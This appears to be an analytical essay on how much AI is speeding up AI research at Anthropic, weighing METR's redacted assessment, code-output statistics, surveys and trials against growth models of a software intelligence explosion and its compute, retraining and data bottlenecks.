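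Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The AI contribution METR describes is therefore mostly help for human researchers.

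Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted the rest of METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

Tadepalli argues that the 80% is too high because it leaves out the chips used for experiments, which are separate from those used for training runs. Software progress, in a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli borrows, is proportional to

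$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them about *K* times as many chips to test their ideas. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share leaves 44% for AI.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, without the company's allocation data. The split between AI and chips also depends partly on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could fairly credit AI with the whole gain. The distinction still matters for a company's budget, because a speedup that needs proportionally more chips does not save money.

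### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

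Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. Outsiders can argue about the chart of index scores, as dprkay did, but they cannot check the 80% figure.

There are fairly good reasons to trust METR. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

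Earlier, in August, Anthropic published a risk report that described AI's effect on its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version included two details missing from the public one: a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure might exceed it. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

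The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### From eight times the code to faster research

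Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are averaged over everyone who had contributed in the previous twelve months.

Eight times the code doesn't produce eight times the research, because researchers also think, discuss, and wait for results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what the code figure implies. In the simplest version, *M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in a researcher's total output:

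$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

This assumes that researchers spent half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. The first assumption matters a lot. *U* would be 2.0 if coding took a third of their time and 1.7 if it took a quarter.

Kwa then asks how much non-coding work holds researchers back. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At *σ* = 0 it can't, and Amdahl's law applies. If coding was half the job, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Anthropic's code grew eightfold, so a strict bottleneck of this kind looks impossible.

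For higher values of *σ*, the eightfold increase determines how much faster coding must have become and how researchers now divide their time:

| *σ* | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
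| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes from row to row. If other work is a tight bottleneck, coding must have become enormously faster to explain so much code, and researchers can spend the freed hours on the bottleneck. If extra code substitutes easily for other work, a modest speedup is enough to explain the increase, because researchers would now be coding nearly all day. Kwa rules out the first row because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

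All of this assumes that researchers use their time sensibly and only produce code worth producing, which may be too generous. AI makes it easy to build things nobody would have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing the progress of an experiment. Redwood Research made a similar point in 2025, guessing that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Some researchers may also write more code because it has become fun.

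AI-written code can also be longer for the same function. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4. Kwa applies this correction to a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times, compared with 2.33 to 2.66 without the correction. Longer code probably can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

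Kwa's central estimate of the gain to researchers from coding agents alone is 2.5 times. That figure could fall below 2 without extreme assumptions. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long and half of it nearly worthless, the real increase would be 2.7 times and the gain to researchers only 1.6 times.

### Staff surveys and developer trials

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In March 2026, the median respondent to an internal survey reported a fourfold increase in output. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

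According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if the March figure were literally true, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up in exchange for employees who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. The company's February 2026 risk report cited one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended larger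 samples and finer answer options, which would help with some of these problems but not with the basic one, that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own May survey, and calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because they measure how long the work takes. In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A second trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time needed by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These central estimates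 mean developers worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, far below the multiples reported at Anthropic, and both intervals include no effect.

The second trial probably understates the benefit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these may be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Timing also became unreliable because some developers now run several agents at once. The trials tested older models than those behind Anthropic's 2026 figures. They remain useful mainly as a warning about self-reports, because developers in the first trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

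### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress, because labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra works backwards from METR's result in two steps. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra progress. If they normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3.

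Better methods in turn require both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra rounds this up to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but the estimate is very rough and the polls are weak support for it.

Running the same calculation forwards from Kwa's estimate gives a smaller effect. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive improve methods about 1.66 times as fast. If methods supply half to two-thirds of progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, which is near METR's estimate with all developers included and well below a factor of two.

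Several things could explain the gap. Kwa's figure covers only coding, and only in the second quarter, before Anthropic had the models it was using in October. Extra chips for experiments would add to the effect. The index may also overstate how much Anthropic has accelerated. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these matters most, and the code figures aren't independent confirmation of the doubling. Forecasters have nonetheless shortened their timelines because of METR's report.

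### What the acceleration means for cost

METR's result bears on one part of the cost of AI, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace requires effective compute to grow 144-fold a year. With training compute still growing fourfold, better methods must contribute a factor of 36. A developer could then match last year's model with a thirty-sixth of the computation instead of a third.

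This result depends heavily on the estimate of acceleration. At 1.4 times the old pace, methods would contribute a factor of about 8, and at 1.1 times, slightly under 4. It also leaves out the cost of producing answers, which rises if a model gains extra points by reasoning for longer. In every version of the example, the developer's newest training run uses four times as much computation as the previous year's.

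AI-written kernels can't explain much of such an acceleration by making training runs cheaper. Going from a factor of 3 to a factor of 36 requires a further 12-fold gain within a year, while raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would provide a one-time gain of 2.5-fold. The savings developers have published for whole training runs are closer to 1%. Faster kernels also may not count towards METR's result. If METR measured training compute in operations performed, a more efficient run would count as using more compute, and METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause.

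Code that improves efficiency could still have helped indirectly, by letting more experiments run on the same chips. But AI could also have helped by preparing better training data, building evaluations, writing the code for experiments or, as in TasteVal, choosing which experiments to run. Better data is an especially strong candidate because Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most past software progress. According to Bot Mutiny, METR did not publish a breakdown of the acceleration, or of AI's share of it, by stage of training.

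METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress that would help to separate these contributions, but Anthropic redacted them. METR had also planned to check how the company divides its computing between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

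## How far software alone could accelerate AI progress

If the stock of AI chips stopped growing, higher utilisation could make training at most about 2.5 times as efficient, and only once. Better methods could raise efficiency about 270-fold in three years if AI made them improve 1.7 times as fast as they have historically. Even that would be slower than recent overall progress, because the number of chips has also been growing. Software alone could keep accelerating progress only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, and the evidence on whether this happens is evenly balanced.

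### The growth model

Most studies of this question use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technological progress in general. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a chip does with the current methods, and *R* the research input, which is the effort that goes into improving those methods. Then

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \delta R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of *S*, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves at half the rate for the same effort.

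Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to

$$S^{\lambda - \beta}$$

and it rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, or in other words if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. This ratio is called the returns to research. It gives the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

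These examples assume that *β* is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If *λ* is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. Software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in 45 months, and by then its efficiency doubles every three months. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after seven and a half years, which is impossible for real software, so the model must fail before then. If *λ* is 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. Software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient, but this takes 84 months, and by then its efficiency doubles only once a year.

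### Estimates of the returns to research

When growth is steady, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing either exponent. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

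The language-model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which they acknowledge has serious problems. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume constant progress. When they instead measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing, their figures implied returns of about 0.96.

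Counting AI researchers also treats many weak ones as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli's model avoids this by requiring AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to learn new ones. Unless AI learns new tasks, the ones left to humans limit overall progress. As it learns them, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, so it must also use those chips more efficiently.

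Tadepalli estimates the second kind of progress from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. Its estimated returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Returns to both kinds of progress exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs. Inference efficiency is the relevant kind because it determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, so a faster serving kernel contributes directly.

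Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next tripling to come as quickly, those seven points must make research effort about three times as productive, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, which is only 9% per point even if the self-reports are accurate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point is rising.

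### When experiments need chips

The simple growth model lets research input grow in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that includes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which Kwa also used for coding and other research work. With equal weights on experiment compute *K* and labour *L*, it is

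$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily labour can replace compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per worker by *σ*%. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become.

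The table shows how much research input rises when labour increases and chips stay fixed:

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

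The ceilings differ enormously, but the results at ten times the labour are fairly similar. Anthropic's present speedup is poor evidence about where the ceiling is, because a company that had doubled its pace of research could be far below the ceiling or almost at it.

At *σ* = 1 there is no ceiling, but fixed chips still reduce the returns to research, because only one of the two inputs is growing. The returns then have to be multiplied by labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill put this at about a third, based on how AI companies divide their research spending, while Greenblatt's model uses 0.55. The table applies both weights to the published estimates, including one from Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

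| Estimate | Returns if chips don't matter | With labour's weight at 0.55 | With labour's weight at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Tadepalli, language models | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.63 |

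Four of the five estimates exceed 1 if chips don't matter, but only one does with the higher labour weight, and none do with the lower. So how far labour can replace chips matters at least as much as how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Why one study gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, GPU rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

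The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. A second version of the analysis gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

The first version measures compute in operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so many more that compute took a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if compute and labor are good substitutes. The second version measures compute in near-frontier experiments, the number of full-sized training runs that a company's research compute could support. Training runs grew in size faster than operations got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Compute still took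 a growing share of spending, as one would expect if companies couldn't do without those experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which especially undermines the second version. The first version is also weak, because its estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where a fixed supply of chips imposes a ceiling.

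If *σ* is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for runaway growth is the same as in the simple model, *λ*/*β* above 1. If *σ* is below 1, runaway growth requires *β* to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced runaway growth without any AI.

### Replies to the compute objection

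In other industries, *σ* is usually below 1. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which, if it applied to AI, would limit research to about six times its present pace. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

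His most important reply is that research progress depends on the number of experiments, not the number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow together, so a fixed supply of chips no longer sets a fixed limit on progress.

Accelerating AI progress through software alone works only if small experiments are informative. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that researchers need tests close to the size of the largest models, which get bigger as software improves. Davidson answers that for a decade training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress hasn't slowed.

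That is a good argument against a strict limit, but small experiments can still mislead. The 2020 advice on dividing compute between parameters and text looked nearly right in small tests, but on a run of 10²⁴ operations it would have required 18 times as much compute as the later rule. Better judgement about experiments might help, and it is improving quickly. In TasteVal, skill directly replaced compute when Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the GPU time.

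Davidson thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1 in AI research. In that range, the limit would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal later, as the table above shows. He gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion by a very demanding standard, a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

### The case for acceleration in 2027

The strongest recent case for fast acceleration starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

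All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 speedup, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because most runs that reach 1.7 by November grow faster than that. Simpler extrapolations of research taste give July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. These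 methods aren't independent, since most rely on data from the same company.

Cotra goes further, arguing that if AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, better models should speed them up still more. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also points out that easy ideas would run out faster, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and grow faster still to increase it. The forecast therefore depends, as before, on how *λ* compares with *β*, which can't be determined from a single year of faster progress.

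The number of chips wasn't constant during that year either. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold annually. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI must have started from 1% or less, and it can't repeat the increase. Some of the recent speedup may come from a one-time shift of chips to internal coding inference.

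The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the group's date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates forward only slightly, but three months later the group brought them forward sharply in response to the METR report. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been wrong. Responding to strong new evidence is reasonable, but METR's own alternative estimates of the total acceleration go as low as 1.1.

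The 2025 model's results are also more mixed than its headline dates. In the model, automated coding matters less as a company runs short of chips for experiments, and further acceleration has to come from better research taste. In some simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. The model also includes growth in the chip supply, so its forecasts are not for software alone.

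### Delays from retraining and data

AI researchers can't benefit from a better training method until someone has trained a new model with it. If a training run takes 100 days, a company can complete at most three in a row in a year. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress but doesn't prevent it.

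The reason is that companies can shorten their runs as progress speeds up. A longer run uses more compute but starts with older methods. With a fixed number of chips, the best length for a run is one year divided by the yearly growth rate of efficiency in logarithms:

$$T = \frac{1}{\ln(\text{yearly gain})}$$

The delay is about 11 months at a gain of 3 times a year, about 6 months at 6.5 times, and 102 days at 36 times. It gets shorter as gains get faster, which is when a long delay would start to be a problem.

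The delay from retraining is still substantial at first. In simulations by Forethought, retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion would last more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one. Some improvements avoid the delay, since a company can install a faster serving kernel the same day and fine-tune an existing model in much less time than it takes to train a new one.

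Training data may be a harder problem, because better data seems to account for much of past progress. Companies now get it by filtering human writing, paying experts for examples, and building exercises from software that people wrote. Experts will have nothing more to teach AI once it is better than they are. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow progress, but points out that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. The argument is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Kernel writing can be checked this way, so AI could become far better at optimising code while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to score.

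### Three bounds with fixed chips

Three simple calculations show how much software could add to AI progress if no company got any more chips. As before, ordinary progress means that training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, for a combined factor of 12 a year. The last column converts each three-year gain into years of ordinary progress.

| What improves | Gain after one year | Gain after three years | Years of ordinary progress |
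|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation only, from 40% to 100% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 0.4 |
| Small, scale-independent improvements only | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 0.5 |
| All methods at the historical rate, sped up 1.7 times | 6.5 times | 270 times | 2.3 |

**Utilisation.** The first bound is generous because it assumes that engineers or agents eliminate all idle time within a year, whereas human engineers have usually raised utilisation by a factor of only about 1.5 over the life of a chip. Starting from Beam's 21% utilisation, the limit would be a factor of nearly 5, but in either case the gain happens only once. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves the part of the work it is good at until the other parts, or a natural ceiling, hold progress back.

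Higher utilisation would also speed up research, since the same chips could run more experiments. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute, raising utilisation by a factor of 1.5 would make methods improve about 1.2 times as fast. If better methods have historically made training 3 times as efficient each year, the faster pace would add a further efficiency gain of 1.9 times over three years, more than the factor of 1.5 saved directly on training. The true gain would be lower because this calculation ignores ideas getting harder to find, but the effect on research could plausibly be worth as much as the cheaper training runs.

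**Small improvements.** The second bound uses the rate of 1.5 times a year for methods that help about equally at every scale, such as a better optimizer or activation function. AI might speed up work on these too, because agents can test them on small models with little compute. At 1.7 times the old pace, the gains would be 2.0 times after one year and 7.9 times after three, or 0.8 years of ordinary progress.

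The third bound, which covers all methods, applies an AI speedup of 1.7 to the historical factor of 3 a year. Raising 3 to the power of 1.7 gives 6.5 a year. If the number of chips stopped growing, that speedup would not quite make up for the loss. Three years at the faster rate would be worth only 2.3 years of ordinary progress, which includes a 64-fold increase in training compute over three years.

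The 1.7 could also mean something stronger. Lifland and colleagues apply it to the overall pace of progress, while compute was also growing. If compute grows only fourfold a year, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 17 a year to make that pace 1.7 times as fast. If that rate continued on fixed chips, the gain after three years would be about 5,000 times, equal to 3.4 years of ordinary progress, so progress would be slightly faster than in the past even without new chips.

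### Which assumptions matter most

The historical rate of progress has the largest effect on the result, and estimates of it differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues take a rate of 2.5 times a year for large runs from Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, the third bound gives a gain of about 107 times after three years. The 3,360-fold total implies an average rate of 2.1 times a year, which gives 44 times. Epoch AI's rate of 10 times a year gives about 126,000 times. The result also depends on the size of the AI speedup. At the historical rate of 3 times a year, a speedup of 1.3 gives 73 times after three years, and a speedup of 3 gives nearly 20,000 times.

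The third bound also assumes that the faster pace continues. In the past, progress stayed steady while both research staff and compute were growing at least twofold a year. With the chips fixed, AI would have to supply that growth. Every case in the next table starts at the same pace, 6.5 times a year, with *β* set to 0.5 as in the earlier example. The cases differ only in how research input responds to better software.

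| Assumption | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Research input stops growing | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| AI labour grows with efficiency, but *λ*/*β* = 1 and experiments get no more compute (labour's weight 0.55) | 4.8 times | 38 times |
| All research input grows with efficiency, *λ*/*β* = 0.8 | 5.5 times | 86 times |
| All research input grows with efficiency, *λ*/*β* = 1 | 6.5 times | 270 times |
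| All research input grows with efficiency, *λ*/*β* = 1.2 | 7.9 times | 3,700 times |

The highest result is only about twice the lowest after one year, but more than 250 times the lowest after three. During the first year, observers would therefore have trouble telling an explosion from a speedup that later fades, particularly with an index as uncertain as the one METR used.

None of these figures allows for methods that depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T*:

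$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms help while *A* is smaller than *T*, but once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements do nothing until the developer gets more compute. If AI research were like this, progress would soon stop if the supply of chips were fixed, however clever the researchers were.

The truth is probably less extreme, because a new idea can be valuable at the scale that already exists. At the scale of 2017, switching to the transformer from its predecessor was equivalent to having about 77 times as much compute, and later growth in scale made it more valuable. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, one discovery of that size would help more than perfect utilisation and three years of small improvements combined, which come to a factor of about eight.
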